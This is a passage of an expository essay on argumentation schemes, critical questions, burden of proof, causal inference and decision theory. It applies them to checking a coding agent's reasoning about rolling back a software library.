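Suppose a colleague reads step 2 and asks whether the maintainer tested 4.1, and nobody knows. Should the agent stop relying on the note until it finds out, or keep relying on it until the colleague shows that there was no test?

Gordon and colleagues describe two theories of what happens when someone asks a critical question. On the "shifting burden" theory, asking the question returns the burden of proof to the person who made the argument, and the conclusion is suspended until that person gives a suitable answer. Walton held this view in 1996. On the "backup evidence" theory, a question has no effect until the questioner supports it with evidence. Robert Pinto took a similar position, calling critical questions "signposts" that show a critic where to look for counterevidence.

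Both theories have awkward results when applied to every question. If asking a critical question is always enough to suspend a conclusion, a critic who knows nothing about the library can suspend any conclusion about it by reading out the list. But if asking is never enough, an arguer can rely on an expert who had no evidence, as long as nobody can prove the expert had none.

Walton and Gordon think that someone who asks the trustworthiness or consistency question needs evidence, and should be able to point to some dishonesty or name the experts who disagree. They think that asking any of the other four questions weakens the argument even without evidence. Godden and Walton add that the same question can be used in two ways. "Do other experts agree?" may be a simple request for information, which carries no burden of proof, or it may imply that they don't agree, which the questioner then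 has to back up.

Another issue is how much evidence a questioner needs. American lawyers disagree about the same problem in the law of presumptions. Courts presume that a properly addressed and stamped letter arrived. Suppose the addressee testifies that he checks his mail every day and never received it. Walton and Gordon report that on one theory, known as the bursting bubble, this testimony is enough to defeat the presumption. On a rival theory, the addressee must prove that the letter more likely than not failed to arrive.

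### The Carneades model

Gordon and colleagues built a formal model that can treat each question differently. They named it Carneades, after the Greek sceptic. In this model, critical questions become extra premises of the argument, and every premise has one of three types:

- An *ordinary premise* always needs support, unless the parties have already accepted it.
- An *assumption* holds until someone questions it, and from then on needs support.
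- An *exception* is a statement that would defeat the argument. It has no effect until someone supports it.

In their version of the expert scheme, the ordinary premises are that E is an expert in the relevant subject and that E asserts A. The assumptions are that E is credible and that A is based on evidence. The exceptions are that E is unreliable and that other experts disagree. They justify this division partly by who can get the evidence more easily. A critic can show that an expert is unreliable by citing one or two bad cases, while the arguer would have to show that no bad cases exist.

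An argument is *defensible* if all its premises hold, which for an exception means that nobody has adequately supported it. A statement is *acceptable* if the arguments for and against it meet the proof standard that applies to it. Gordon and colleagues define three such standards:

- *Scintilla of evidence*: there is at least one defensible argument for the statement.
- *Best argument*: some defensible argument for it has priority over every defensible argument against it.
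- *Dialectical validity*: there is at least one defensible argument for it and none against it.

We can apply the model to step 2 with the lowest standard, a scintilla of evidence. Suppose everyone accepts the two ordinary premises, ignoring the gap between "stable" and "safe".

1. The agent writes the step. Nobody has questioned the assumptions or supported the exceptions, so the conclusion is acceptable.
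2. A colleague asks whether the maintainer tested 4.1. The assumption about evidence now needs support and has none, so the conclusion is no longer acceptable, although nobody has found anything wrong with the note.
3. The agent finds the maintainer's published test results. The conclusion is acceptable again.
4. The colleague asks whether other experts disagree. This concerns an exception, so the question alone changes nothing.
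5. The colleague finds a security researcher's warning about 4.1. The exception now has support, and the argument fails.

The same evidence can lead to different outcomes under different proof standards. Gordon and colleagues imagine a murder trial in which one witness says that the victim attacked the defendant with a knife, and another says that the defendant had time to run away. If neither testimony has priority, self-defence is acceptable in a criminal court, where the prosecution must disprove it, but not in a civil court, where the defendant must prove it. A team could likewise set a higher standard for the coding agent's claims when a release depends on them.

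The model leaves open which questions should be assumptions and which should be exceptions. Gordon and colleagues call this a matter of policy, which may differ from one field to another. For example, a hospital might be stricter than a team choosing a text editor and want evidence with every appeal to an expert.

### Schemes as defeasible rules

The computer scientist Henry Prakken, one of the authors of Carneades, also treats schemes as part of a logic. Prakken (2011), in *An overview of formal models of argumentation and their application in philosophy*, separates strict rules of inference, which suit deductive steps and are written with →, from defeasible ones, written with ⇒. The expert scheme then becomes a defeasible rule:

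Expert(E, S), Asserts(E, A), In(A, S) ⇒ A

The critical questions point to possible counterarguments. A counterargument can deny one of the original argument's premises, support the opposite conclusion (rebutting), or deny that the argument's rule applies in this case (undercutting). Undercutting requires statements about the rules themselves, so each defeasible rule r has a name n(r), a statement meaning that r applies. An undercutter is an argument for ¬n(r).

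This supplies the internal structure that Dung's graphs left out. In Prakken's framework, an argument must be built from premises using the available rules, and its structure determines where other arguments can attack it. If no rule leads from the moon to broken tests, the moon argument can't be built. The restriction only helps if the rules are good, and whether Walton's schemes and questions can be trusted is a separate matter. Atkinson and Bench-Capon add that Prakken regards most schemes as defeasible rules, but others as compressed descriptions of a whole method of reasoning.

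The type of attack also affects whether strength matters. As Prakken explains in *Argument* (2017), a rebuttal fails if the argument it attacks is stronger, but an undercutter succeeds regardless of strength because it states an exception to the rule. Suppose that the maintainer has twenty years of experience and an anonymous user posts that 4.1 is unsafe. We have to compare the two arguments, and the maintainer's may well be stronger. But if we learn that the maintainer never tests releases before calling them stable, the argument from the maintainer's word fails despite those twenty years. If undercutters also had to be strong enough to succeed, a logic could accept both a strong argument and a weaker argument showing that the strong one doesn't apply.

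The two models classify the six questions differently.

| Question | Prakken's rule | Carneades |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Undercuts | Assumption |
| Field | Attacks a premise | Ordinary premise |
| Opinion | Attacks a premise | Ordinary premise |
| Trustworthiness | Undercuts | Exception |
| Consistency | Rebuts | Exception |
| Backup evidence | Undercuts | Assumption |

Because of the differences over expertise and backup evidence, a checker built on Prakken's model and one built on Carneades could ask the same question about the same step and return opposite verdicts. In Prakken's account of how questions work in a dialogue, someone who suggests an undercutter must bring evidence for it, so step 2 stands if nobody knows whether the maintainer tested 4.1. In Carneades, asking about the test is enough to suspend the step.

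### When nobody is there to ask

These argumentation models were designed for discussions, but a trace has a single author. That difference alone does not rule out using them. Gordon and colleagues note that proponent and opponent are roles, and that one agent can switch between them. Lumer points out that whoever writes or reads an argument can use the critical questions without a dialogue. A language model could apply the questions while it reasons, or a checker could apply them afterwards.

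A lack of objections means less here than in a dispute between two parties. Gordon and colleagues give the example of Dutch civil procedure, in which a court must accept factual claims that the other party does not question. This makes sense because the other party has had an opportunity to object and usually a motive. Nobody had an opportunity to object to step 2, so the lack of objections does not count in its favour.

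In an example from Prakken, Paul wants to persuade Olga of a conclusion but gives only the last step of his reasoning. Olga asks why she should believe his premise. When he gives his reason, she refutes it with a fact she knows, and he withdraws the conclusion. If she had trusted him without asking, they would have agreed on a conclusion that their combined knowledge did not support. A coding agent may be in Paul's position but already have the fact that refutes its reason, like the disk warning that it had read but not connected with the failed test. Asking the agent what a premise rests on might prompt it to make the connection.

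A checker therefore has to decide which questions to treat as asked. In Carneades, if it treats none as asked, every assumption holds, and step 2 passes as long as its ordinary premises do. If it treats all of them as asked, every assumption needs support, just as an ordinary premise does. Step 2 would then fail because the agent wrote only one line about the maintainer, but so would many good steps that don't spell everything out.

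Godden and Walton suggest a middle course, in which an argument is acceptable only if its critical questions can in principle be answered, but the arguer need not have answered each one. A checker following this standard would not penalise the agent merely for leaving the maintainer's test results out of the trace, but it would have to look for them outside the trace.

Exceptions are harder because someone has to look for them. If the burden belongs with whoever can get the evidence more easily, it belongs with a coding agent that has internet access rather than a checker that sees only text. The consistency question would then become an assumption, and the agent would have to show, when asked, that it had looked for warnings about 4.1. If the checker can search too, the question could remain an exception and the checker could look for the warnings itself. Prakken points out that the more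 thorough the search for counterarguments, the more confident we can be in an argument that survives it. A checker that reports "no exception found" should therefore also report where it looked.

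## Are the critical questions complete, and what justifies them?

How well a search for exceptions works depends on the questions that guide it. *Diagramming, Argumentation Schemes And Critical Questions* (2002) describes the wording of Walton's 1996 collection of schemes as "rough and ready". Walton abstracted his schemes from everyday arguments, but people often argue badly, so a common pattern is not necessarily a good one. He tried to separate strong patterns from fallacious ones, but Lumer objects that he never stated his criteria.

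### Do the schemes lead to justified beliefs?

Lumer judges the 2008 compendium as one might judge a tool, by whether it does its job. He takes the job of an argument to be leading people to justified beliefs that are true, probably true or close to the truth, and sets four conditions for a theory of argument:

- *Effectiveness*: the arguments it classes as good lead to acceptable beliefs, and different people who apply its criteria get the same result.
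- *Completeness*: it covers all the good types of argument.
- *Efficiency*: its criteria are easy to apply.
- *Justification*: it shows that its criteria serve their purpose better than the alternatives would.

He concludes that Walton's theory meets none of them. By his count, 79 of the 104 schemes fail to guarantee an acceptable conclusion. A non-deductive argument can pass his test if, for example, it makes its conclusion 95 per cent probable and claims no more than that. Four of the 79 are deductively valid but contain a false premise. Another 18, including the argument from expert opinion, need only a few extra premises, usually a statistical generalisation and whatever the critical questions ask about. The other 57 have no easy repair, including one that concludes that a claim is true because everybody in some group accepts it.

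The questions are also spread unevenly across the schemes, since forty-nine schemes have none and others have as many as seven. The expert scheme includes a question about whether other experts agree, but the closely related argument from position to know, which covers sources such as eyewitnesses, has no question about whether other witnesses agree. Lumer compares learning the schemes to learning a language by memorising whole sentences, without the vocabulary or grammar needed to make new ones.

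The figure of 79 comes from one critic's classification, and the standard is stricter than Walton intended, since he meant his schemes only to create a presumption. But this reply doesn't explain why a particular scheme should create one. Walton also pointed out that the schemes run consistently in a computer program, Carneades. Lumer answers that the program would run a fallacious scheme just as readily. Any automatic checker can likewise apply a bad rule consistently.

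Walton later defended the scheme by its results, in a 2013 paper with Giovanni Sartor. They argued that a policy of believing experts, unless there is reason not to, serves our goals better than having no such policy. Their reasons were that experts tend to have true beliefs about their subject, people usually say what they believe, and true beliefs usually lead to better choices. Lumer considers this a step forward but too weak, because it compares Walton's scheme only with having no scheme, not with rival schemes. The argument also doesn't cover the critical questions, so it gives no reason for having these six rather than others.

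### Replacing the questions with probabilities

Lumer would derive good arguments from general principles of logic, probability theory and, for practical steps, decision theory. He illustrates this with the argument from position to know. In Walton's version, a source is in a position to know about a subject and asserts p, so p is true. Its three critical questions are whether the source is in a position to know, whether it did assert p, and whether it is honest.

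Two of these questions only check the stated premises. We could add the source's honesty as a third premise, which would leave no questions to ask, but the conclusion could still be false. An honest and well-placed source might not have looked into the matter, might have made a mistake or forgotten the answer, or might have an unusual reason to lie on this occasion. Something other than the questions must therefore explain why the premises support the conclusion. Lumer's version supplies a statistical premise:

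1. The source is in a position to know about the subject of p.
2. The source is honest.
3. The source asserts p.
4. When an honest person asserts something within their competence, it is true in about 95 per cent of cases.
5. The audience has no better relevant information about the source and p than premises 1 to 4.
6. Therefore, the probability of p is 0.95.

Walton had rejected this kind of reading because, if two equally well-placed sources contradict each other, p and not-p would each have a probability of 0.95, but their probabilities must add up to 1. Lumer replies that premise 5 is false once the second source has spoken, so we have to recalculate the probability using both statements. He adds that the objection is a bigger problem for Walton's own scheme, which has no such premise and would support both p and not-p.

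The probabilistic version specifies how strong the support is and where it comes from, and it requires recalculating that strength when relevant evidence arrives. However, the 95 per cent figure is only an illustration. In step 2 of the coding agent's trace, the agent infers from a maintainer's note that version 4.1 is safe. To assign a real probability to that inference, someone would have to find out how often such notes are right. The answer would depend on which notes they counted, which is the generality problem again.

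Premise 5 is also difficult to check, because better information could come from anywhere. Lumer treats critical questions about undercutting defeaters as ways of asking whether premise 5 is true, and recommends them as aids to the search for such information. A checker that used his version would therefore still need a list of critical questions to guide its search.

### The defence from cogency

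Pinto objects to the schemes for a different reason. An argument can fit a scheme and still give its conclusion no support, for example because a premise is unacceptable. Pinto concludes that fitting a scheme cannot give an argument its force. Whoever uses a scheme has to justify using it on that occasion, and the evaluation depends mainly on the judgment of the person assessing the argument.

Godden and Walton reply that this would count equally against deductive logic. "Version 4.1 is safe, therefore version 4.1 is safe" is valid but gives nobody a reason to believe it, and a valid argument with a false premise doesn't establish its conclusion either. If validity is a useful standard despite such cases, fitting a scheme can be one too. They note that Pinto seems willing to accept the consequence for deductive logic.

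Logicians can prove that a valid form never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, but nobody can prove from a scheme's form alone that it establishes a presumption in normal circumstances. Godden and Walton draw on Blair to explain the presumption. Someone who accepts the premises and the pattern of inference but rejects the conclusion, without suggesting that anything is wrong in this case, must believe that there is a defeater for which they have no evidence. Blair considers this inconsistent in practice. His argument explains why we should accept the conclusion once we have accepted the pattern, but it does not show which patterns to accept, and someone who thinks that full moons break tests could use the same reasoning.

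Blair also asked how to determine the right number and kind of questions for a scheme. Godden and Walton answer that a question belongs on the list if it tests one of the three parts of cogency (relevance, acceptability and sufficiency) and targets a typical weakness of that kind of argument. In the expert scheme, the field and opinion questions test acceptability and the other four test sufficiency. For step 2, their criterion rules out asking whether the maintainer writes politely, because politeness doesn't affect any part of cogency.

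This gives a reason for each question, but it doesn't settle how much support is sufficient or which weaknesses are typical. Lumer complains that Walton and his co-authors never explain how much support is sufficient. Which weaknesses are typical depends on the setting. An expert witness in court and a software maintainer may go wrong in different ways, so a list that works well for one could miss common failures of the other. To find out, we would need records of how such arguments fail.

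### What a finite list leaves out

Suppose the maintainer is an honest expert on the library's security, has tested 4.1 thoroughly and says outright that it is safe, and no other expert disagrees. Step 2 then passes all six questions. But an attacker has replaced the copy of 4.1 on the download server with a malicious one, and the agent will install that copy. The questions are about the expert and the expert's claim, so good answers to them do not reveal the switch.

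We could add a question about whether the agent's copy is the one the maintainer tested. Even then, 4.1 might be safe on its own but unsafe alongside another package the team uses. Godden and Walton accept that the questions cover only typical failures, so answering them all is not enough to show that an argument is good.

In 2020, Shiyang Yu and Frank Zenker proposed a complete list of critical questions. They started from a form that they think all schemes share: "premise; if premise, then conclusion; so conclusion". An objection can attack the premise, the inference or the conclusion, so they first ask whether each of the three is correct. They then split the questions about the inference and the conclusion into narrower ones and specify what to do after each answer. The table applies their list to step 2.

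| Question | Answer for step 2 | What to do after each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the premise correct? | Yes, the maintainer called 4.1 stable | Yes: continue. No or unclear: reject |
| What category does the premise put its subject in? | Releases that their maintainer calls stable | Clear: continue. Unclear: reject |
| How is the premise supposed to support the conclusion? | Such releases are usually safe | Clear: continue. Unclear: reject |
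| Does this connection hold necessarily? | No | Yes: accept. No or unclear: continue |
| Is the subject an exception? | Unclear | Yes: reject. No: accept. Unclear: continue |
| Is there more relevant evidence? | Yes, such as bug reports | Yes: add it and start again. No: continue. Unclear: reject |
| Are there other arguments against the conclusion? | Not reached yet | Yes: weigh both sides. No: accept |

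The list now covers the malicious copy, because that copy makes 4.1 an exception to the rule that releases called stable are usually safe. But the list is complete because its questions are so general. The question "Is 4.1 an exception?" does not suggest comparing the downloaded file with the original, and an assessor who had not thought of tampering might answer "no". The procedure would then accept step 2 before reaching the questions about further evidence and counterarguments. To answer "no" safely, an assessor needs to know all the exceptions, which a specific list was meant to supply.

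A general list is more useful for finding gaps in specific ones, and Yu and Zenker hope theirs will help people write better questions for particular schemes. Lumer sorted the 168 questions and similar entries in Walton's compendium by type and found large gaps. Sixty-four ask about undercutting defeaters and 52 ask whether a premise is true, but only one asks about a missing premise, and none asks what justifies the inference itself. A checker could use general questions to see which kinds of objection it had neglected, and specific ones to decide which file or record to check.

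### One argument, several schemes

So far we have assumed that step 2 is an argument from expert opinion. We could equally treat the maintainer as someone in a position to know, a scheme with only three critical questions. Suppose a security researcher has published a warning about 4.1. One critical question in the expert opinion scheme is whether other experts agree, so a checker using it should look for the warning. The position-to-know scheme has no such question, so on the same evidence step 2 passes if the maintainer is honest, well placed and did make the claim.

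In *On Argumentation Schemes and the Natural Classification of Arguments*, Katzav and Reed (2004) look for a way to tell argument types apart that does not depend on who is arguing or why. On their account, an argument represents one fact as "conveying" another, meaning that in the circumstances the first fact makes the second certain or likely. This might be because one fact causes the other, for example, or because a thing belongs to a certain class. Two arguments are of the same type if they rely on the same relation and use it in the same direction. Arguing that a regime fell because an army attacked it goes from cause to effect. Arguing that a massive force must have attacked because the regime fell relies on the same relation but goes from effect to cause, so it is a different type.

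Some familiar ways of sorting arguments fail this test. The linguist Manfred Kienpointner separates arguments for controversial claims from arguments against them, but whether a claim is controversial depends on the audience. An argument's wording can also mislead readers about its type. Katzav and Reed imagine someone arguing that John thinks he ought to go home because a certain woman told him so and he always believes her. They classify this argument as causal because it explains how John came to have a belief, even though the word "ought" makes it look like a moral argument.

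Classifying step 2 as "expert opinion" identifies the source of its evidence but doesn't explain why that evidence makes the conclusion likely. One plausible explanation is that the maintainer called 4.1 stable because it did well in testing. Step 2 would then be an inference from an effect, the note, to its cause. This suggests asking whether the maintainer would have called 4.1 stable even if it were unsafe, as would happen on a project that marks every release as stable after two weeks.

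| Reading of step 2 | Questions to ask | Do they ask about other experts? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | Six, on the expert, the claim and the evidence | Yes |
| Position to know | Is the maintainer well placed and honest, and did the maintainer say it? | No |
| Effect to cause | Would the maintainer have said it anyway? | No |
| Sign | Is being called stable really a sign of being safe? | No |

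The last row comes from pragma-dialectics, van Eemeren's approach, which treats appeals to authority as a kind of argument from sign and adds questions for them. In *Argument schemes*, van Eemeren and Bart Garssen distinguish two subtypes only if they rest on different principles and call for different questions. This rule avoids distinctions that don't affect the assessment. But we can apply it only if we already know which questions to ask about an argument, so we can't use it to decide whether the question about other experts belongs with step 2.

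Another rival is Jean Wagemans's Periodic Table of Arguments, which classifies arguments by their form and by the kinds of statement they combine. In *Revisiting Computational Models of Argument Schemes*, Visser, Lawrence and colleagues report that annotators applied both this table and Walton's typology to arguments from the 2016 US presidential debates. Both systems can therefore cover the same material, but the fact that people can apply a system's labels does not show that it leads to the right questions.

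Godden and Walton let the classification depend on its purpose, which is reasonable for a textbook, but a checker has to return one verdict on step 2. We also can't expect the text to settle which scheme is correct. *Some Critical Questions about Critical Questions* points out that mathematical proofs with missing premises have a unique reconstruction, whereas reconstructing an everyday argument is a matter of interpretation. A cautious checker could ask the questions from every plausible scheme. It would then find the researcher's warning, but it would also have to ask more questions and would have more chances to reject a good step because nobody had written down an answer.

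### When can the questioning stop?

Suppose we ask whether the maintainer tested 4.1, and the agent answers that the project's website lists the test results. This answer is another argument, which relies on the website, so we can ask who runs the site and whether the results are for 4.1. The answers to those questions will rely on further sources. *Argument schemes* describes the same pattern in ordinary discussions, where the type of argument someone gives in reply to a critical question determines which questions come next.

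The philosopher Hans Albert argued that any attempt to justify a claim goes on forever, goes in a circle, or stops at an arbitrary point. He called this the Münchhausen trilemma. Van Eemeren and Garssen reply that a stopping point isn't arbitrary if both sides have already accepted it. Their example is a Scrabble player who defends a word by saying that it is in the dictionary. This settles the matter if the players agreed beforehand to go by a dictionary, but it is irrelevant if they agreed to allow only words that everyone at the table knows.

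A team could make similar agreements for its coding agent, for example that test results from a clean server need no further support. Questions about 4.1 would then stop at those results. But an agreed starting point can still be false. If the clean server has an undetected fault, the checker will accept every conclusion that rests on its results. An agent reasoning alone has nobody to agree with, so the team has to choose the starting points in advance.

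Godden and Walton instead use the burden of proof, so questioning on a point ends when whoever has the burden cannot meet it. Since even a brief answer passes the burden to the questioner, nobody can keep asking "How do you know?" forever. But this rule assumes that the questioner can find faults, and a weak one would let the agent's first answer stand. Lumer objects to making an argument's quality depend on the questioner at all, since a bad argument does not improve when the listener is gullible.

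Lumer's own method checks a conclusion only against a fixed body of information. The conclusion is acceptable if it follows by the rules of probability and nothing in that body supports a stronger or conflicting conclusion. For step 2, the body might be everything the agent has read so far. The verdict then doesn't depend on who asks the questions, but Lumer requires the information to be consistent and to include a justification for every item that can have one. An agent's collection of logs, web pages and notes is unlikely to meet that condition, and checking whether it does would raise many of the same questions the rule was meant to settle.

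A more practical rule is that an agent could make a check only if the expected benefit is greater than the effort. Lumer notes that people similarly settle for an option that may not be the best when searching further would take more effort than it is worth. Suppose that installing an unsafe version would waste ten hours, or 600 minutes. A search for security warnings takes one minute and has a 2 per cent chance of revealing a problem in time, so it saves 0.02 × 600 = 12 minutes on average and is worth doing. Reading all of the library's code takes 50 hours, so it would not be worth doing even if it were certain to find a problem. The rule assumes that the agent knows roughly how likely each check is to find something and how much harm a mistake would do, so an agent that has never heard of tampered downloads will put the value of checking for them at zero.

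## What more do causal and practical steps need?

The agent can answer most questions about the maintainer's note by looking something up, such as a bug report or a test result. Step 1, the claim that the upgrade caused the failed test, and step 3, the decision to go back to version 4.1, are harder to check. Critical questions can help a checker find the weak points in both, but it may be unable to answer those questions even with every relevant record. It also needs a causal model for step 1 and a way to weigh outcomes for step 3.

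### From correlation to cause

Step 1 relies on the timing of a single failure. Suppose the agent looks for more evidence and finds that builds (a build is one attempt to assemble and test the software) fail more often with the upgrade than without it. Its argument then fits a scheme that Walton called the argument from correlation to cause. Demollin (2021), in *The argument from correlation to cause in science communication*, gives Walton's 1996 version:

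- Premise: there is a positive correlation between A and B.
- Conclusion: A causes B.

Walton thought that such arguments are often reasonable as presumptions but tend to be weak, because people overlook other factors. Leo Groarke and Christopher Tindale write these factors into the scheme as extra premises. The correlation must not be due to chance or to a common cause of A and B, and B must not be the cause of A. Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, a proposal for recording and checking the reasoning of AI agents, keep them as critical questions:

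1. Is the correlation real or an artefact?
2. Could a third factor produce both A and B?
3. Could B cause A?
4. Is there a plausible mechanism?
5. Would the relation survive an intervention?

Each question identifies a real risk for step 1. For the first, suppose the server deletes the records of passing builds that had no upgrade. Every remaining build without the upgrade would be a failure, so the upgrade would seem to prevent failures. For the third, a team might install upgrades because its tests are failing. The second question matters most here because we already know of a third factor, the full disk.

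### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question, which call for different evidence.

- *Association* concerns what we observe together. Do builds with the upgrade fail more often? The quantity is P(failure | upgrade), the proportion of failures among builds that had the upgrade.
- *Intervention* concerns what would happen if we acted. If we installed the upgrade on every server, how many builds would fail? Pearl writes this as P(failure | do(upgrade)). The "do" means that we impose the upgrade, whatever usually determines which servers get it.
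- *Counterfactuals* concern what would have happened in a particular case. This build failed after the upgrade. Would it have passed without it?

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that evidence from one level does not by itself justify a claim at a higher one. Step 1 is a claim about one particular failure, so it belongs to the third level. Step 3 depends on what would happen if the team went back to 4.1, which is a question about an intervention. The agent's evidence for both steps is an association.

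We can see the difference in some invented data on 100 builds.

| | With the upgrade | Without the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Full disk | 28 of 35 failed (80%) | 8 of 10 failed (80%) |
| Free disk | 3 of 15 failed (20%) | 8 of 40 failed (20%) |
| All builds | 31 of 50 failed (62%) | 16 of 50 failed (32%) |

Overall, the failure rate is 30 percentage points higher with the upgrade. But the upgrade makes no difference among builds with a full disk or among builds with free disk space. Builds with the upgrade fail more often only because more of them had a full disk.

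It is tempting to conclude that the upgrade is harmless. That would be right if, for example, a maintenance program starts whenever a disk is full and installs any pending updates. The full disk would then cause both the upgrade and the failure. To find the effect of the upgrade, we compare builds with the same disk state and weight the results by how common each state is. Since 45 of the 100 builds had a full disk,

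P(failure | do(upgrade)) = 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.47.

The calculation without the upgrade uses the same numbers and also gives 0.47, so the effect of the upgrade is zero.

Now suppose instead that the new version of the library fills the disk with huge temporary files, and that nothing else affects both the upgrade and the failures. The upgrade then causes the extra failures by filling the disk. Comparing only builds with the same disk state would remove the effect we want to measure, so we should compare all builds with the upgrade to all builds without it. The upgrade raises the failure rate from 32 to 62 per cent.

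The table is the same in both cases, so no calculation on its numbers can tell us which case we are in. We need a causal model, which we can draw as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. In the first model, arrows run from the disk to both the upgrade and the failure. In the second, one arrow runs from the upgrade to the disk and another from the disk to the failure. The disk might explain the correlation under both models, but step 1 is a mistake under one and close to the truth under the other. Demollin notes the second possibility, where A causes C and C causes B, and counts it as a case of A causing B.

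Other evidence can decide between the models. If the server's log shows that the disks were full before the upgrades began, the upgrades did not fill them. The team could also choose at random which servers to upgrade, so that a full disk could no longer influence the choice. The first model then predicts a 47 per cent failure rate with or without the upgrade, while the second still predicts 62 per cent with it and 32 per cent without it.

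Refuting one argument for a causal claim does not show that the claim is false. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) includes a test question about a hospital where patients who receive Drug X die more often. Doctors there give the drug mainly to the sickest patients, and the expected answer to "Drug X causes higher mortality" is "no". The patients' sickness undercuts the argument from the death rates, but the drug could still be harmful. "Not established" would be a better answer, and a checker trained on "no" might learn to treat every undercutting defeater as a rebuttal.

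Even with the right graph, we may not be able to answer the counterfactual question in step 1. Suppose the upgrade does fill the disks, and that without it the 50 upgraded builds would have failed at the same rate as the other 50. About 16 of the upgraded builds would then have failed anyway, but 31 did fail, so the upgrade caused at least 15 of these failures. It might have caused all 31, if it also prevented 16 failures in other upgraded builds. The probability that a given failed upgraded build would have passed without the upgrade is therefore between 15/31, or 48 per cent, and 100 per cent. If we can also assume that the upgrade never prevents a failure, the probability is 48 per cent.

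Sometimes a checker can't give even a range. In another question from *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, Alice presses a button and a light turns on, and the task is to judge whether the light would have stayed off if she had not pressed it. The expected answer is "conditional", because the light might have had another cause or might already have been on.

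### Can models tell which level a claim is on?

A checker has to recognise which of Pearl's levels a claim belongs to before it can choose the right test. Joshi and colleagues measured how well language models agree about this, using 186 claims from 50 papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Seven models, released up to late 2025, were given the same instructions and worked examples. They rated the level of evidence that each paper's method could provide and the level that each claim asserted.

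The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They had decided in advance to count values above 0.6 as substantial agreement.

| | Alpha | Claims on which all seven agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Level of the method | 0.66 | 69.9% |
| Level of the wording | 0.56 | 34.4% |

The models were thus better at judging what an experiment could establish than what a sentence claimed, and a checker has to compare the two. One model marked the wording as going beyond the evidence in 34 per cent of the claims, while another did so in 66 per cent.

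Some of the disagreement comes from ordinary words with no settled causal meaning. Under the instructions, "encodes", as in "this part of the network encodes the subject of the sentence", counts as a counterfactual claim. But in a checklist for researchers in the same paper, "X encodes Y" counts as a claim about association. Joshi and colleagues also point out that models trained on similar texts may agree and still be wrong. The results are also not direct evidence about reasoning traces, where the typical claim is more like "the upgrade broke the test" than a finding about neural networks.

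### From a goal to an action

Step 3 argues that the team needs a release tonight and that going back to 4.1 would give it one, so the agent should go back to 4.1. This fits Walton's scheme for practical inference, which Lumer traces to Aristotle:

- Major premise: I have a goal g.
- Minor premise: carrying out action a is a means to realise g.
- Conclusion: I ought, practically speaking, to carry out a.

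The scheme has five critical questions.

| Critical question | What it could reveal about step 3 |
|---|---|
| What other goals might conflict with g? | The team also wants to protect its customers' data |
| What alternative actions would also bring about g? | Clear the disk and run the test again |
| Which of these actions is the most efficient? | Clearing the disk may be quicker than changing versions |
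| Is it practically possible to do a? | The agent may not have permission to change versions |
| What other consequences of a matter? | 4.1 may have a security hole |

An agent that asked these questions would probably not go straight back to 4.1. Atkinson and Bench-Capon add to the scheme a value that makes the goal worth pursuing, meaning a general interest such as security or punctuality. In their version, the reasoner argues that in the current circumstances we should perform an action to bring about new circumstances, which will achieve a goal and so promote a value. For step 3, the circumstances are the failed test, the action is going back to 4.1, the new circumstances are a passing test, the goal is tonight's release, and the value is punctuality.

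Breaking the argument up in this way lets a critic ask more questions: whether the circumstances are as the agent describes them, whether the action would change them as the agent expects, whether the new circumstances would achieve the goal, whether the goal really promotes the value, and whether the action would harm some other value. For example, if the release contains only a new colour scheme that nobody is waiting for, publishing it tonight does little for punctuality in any sense that matters. The original scheme would leave the goal itself unexamined.

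Values also help explain why people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about what to do. In Bench-Capon's theory of value-based argumentation, each argument promotes a value, and an audience is a group of people who rank the values in the same order. An attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. Suppose one argument says to go back to 4.1 for the sake of punctuality, and another says not to for the sake of security. A cautious reasoner with only the attack graph would accept neither, but an audience accepts whichever argument promotes the value it ranks higher. A checker therefore has to be told whose ranking to use, because this can't be inferred from the trace.

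But a ranking does not measure how much of each value is at stake. If security always comes first, a one-in-a-million risk of a minor leak outweighs a month's delay.

### Weighing the outcomes

Lumer makes a similar objection to Walton's scheme. It works well enough when there are no conflicting goals or other relevant consequences, but usually there are some, and the scheme gives no guidance on how to deal with them. A bad side effect may be a decisive reason against an action or may be acceptable, depending on how bad and how likely it is, but the scheme includes neither factor. It also covers only the consequences of the proposed action, not those of the alternatives, so it can favour the most efficient option over a less efficient one with much better side effects. According to Lumer, none of the 21 practical schemes in Walton's compendium fixes this. In 2018, Fabrizio Macagno and Walton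 combined several of them into a larger structure, but it still has no probabilities or quantities.

His alternative comes from decision theory. First, we work out how desirable each option is. If an action has possible consequences c₁ to cₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ and desirabilities u₁ to uₙ, and the action itself has desirability u₀, the total is

u = u₀ + p₁u₁ + … + pₙuₙ.

We then compare the totals for all the relevant options and choose the highest.

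Suppose that a release tonight is worth 100 points and that going back to 4.1 has a 0.9 probability of producing one. It also has a 0.3 probability of letting an attacker through the security hole, which would cost 400 points. The action is neither good nor bad in itself, so going back is worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.3 × 400 = 90 − 120 = −30.

Waiting until tomorrow annoys some customers and is worth −10. Going back would very probably achieve the team's goal, but waiting is the less bad option. If the probability of an attack were 0.2 instead of 0.3, going back would be worth +10 and would be the better choice. The decision changes at a probability of 0.25, even though the answers to the critical questions stay the same (there is a security hole, and it conflicts with another goal).

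The calculation includes only the options we thought of, however. The second critical question suggested clearing the disk and running the test again on the new version. In the build data, 80 per cent of builds with a free disk passed, with or without the upgrade. Suppose that clearing the disk costs 5 points of effort, that the team can release if the test passes, and that it otherwise has to wait. This option is worth

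0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−10) − 5 = 73,

far more than either of the others. Decision theory would have chosen waiting with perfect consistency if nobody had asked about alternatives, so the formal method needs the critical questions as much as they need it.

Step 3 also depends on the causal question in step 1, because the 0.9 probability we assumed that going back would produce a release is a prediction about an intervention. If we didn't know the state of the disk and relied on the build data, that probability would be 0.53 under the first causal model and 0.68 under the second. Going back would then be worth −67 or −52, both worse than waiting. Clearing the disk is the best option under both models, provided that the disk stays free during the test. The agent can therefore decide what to do tonight without knowing whether the upgrade was to blame.

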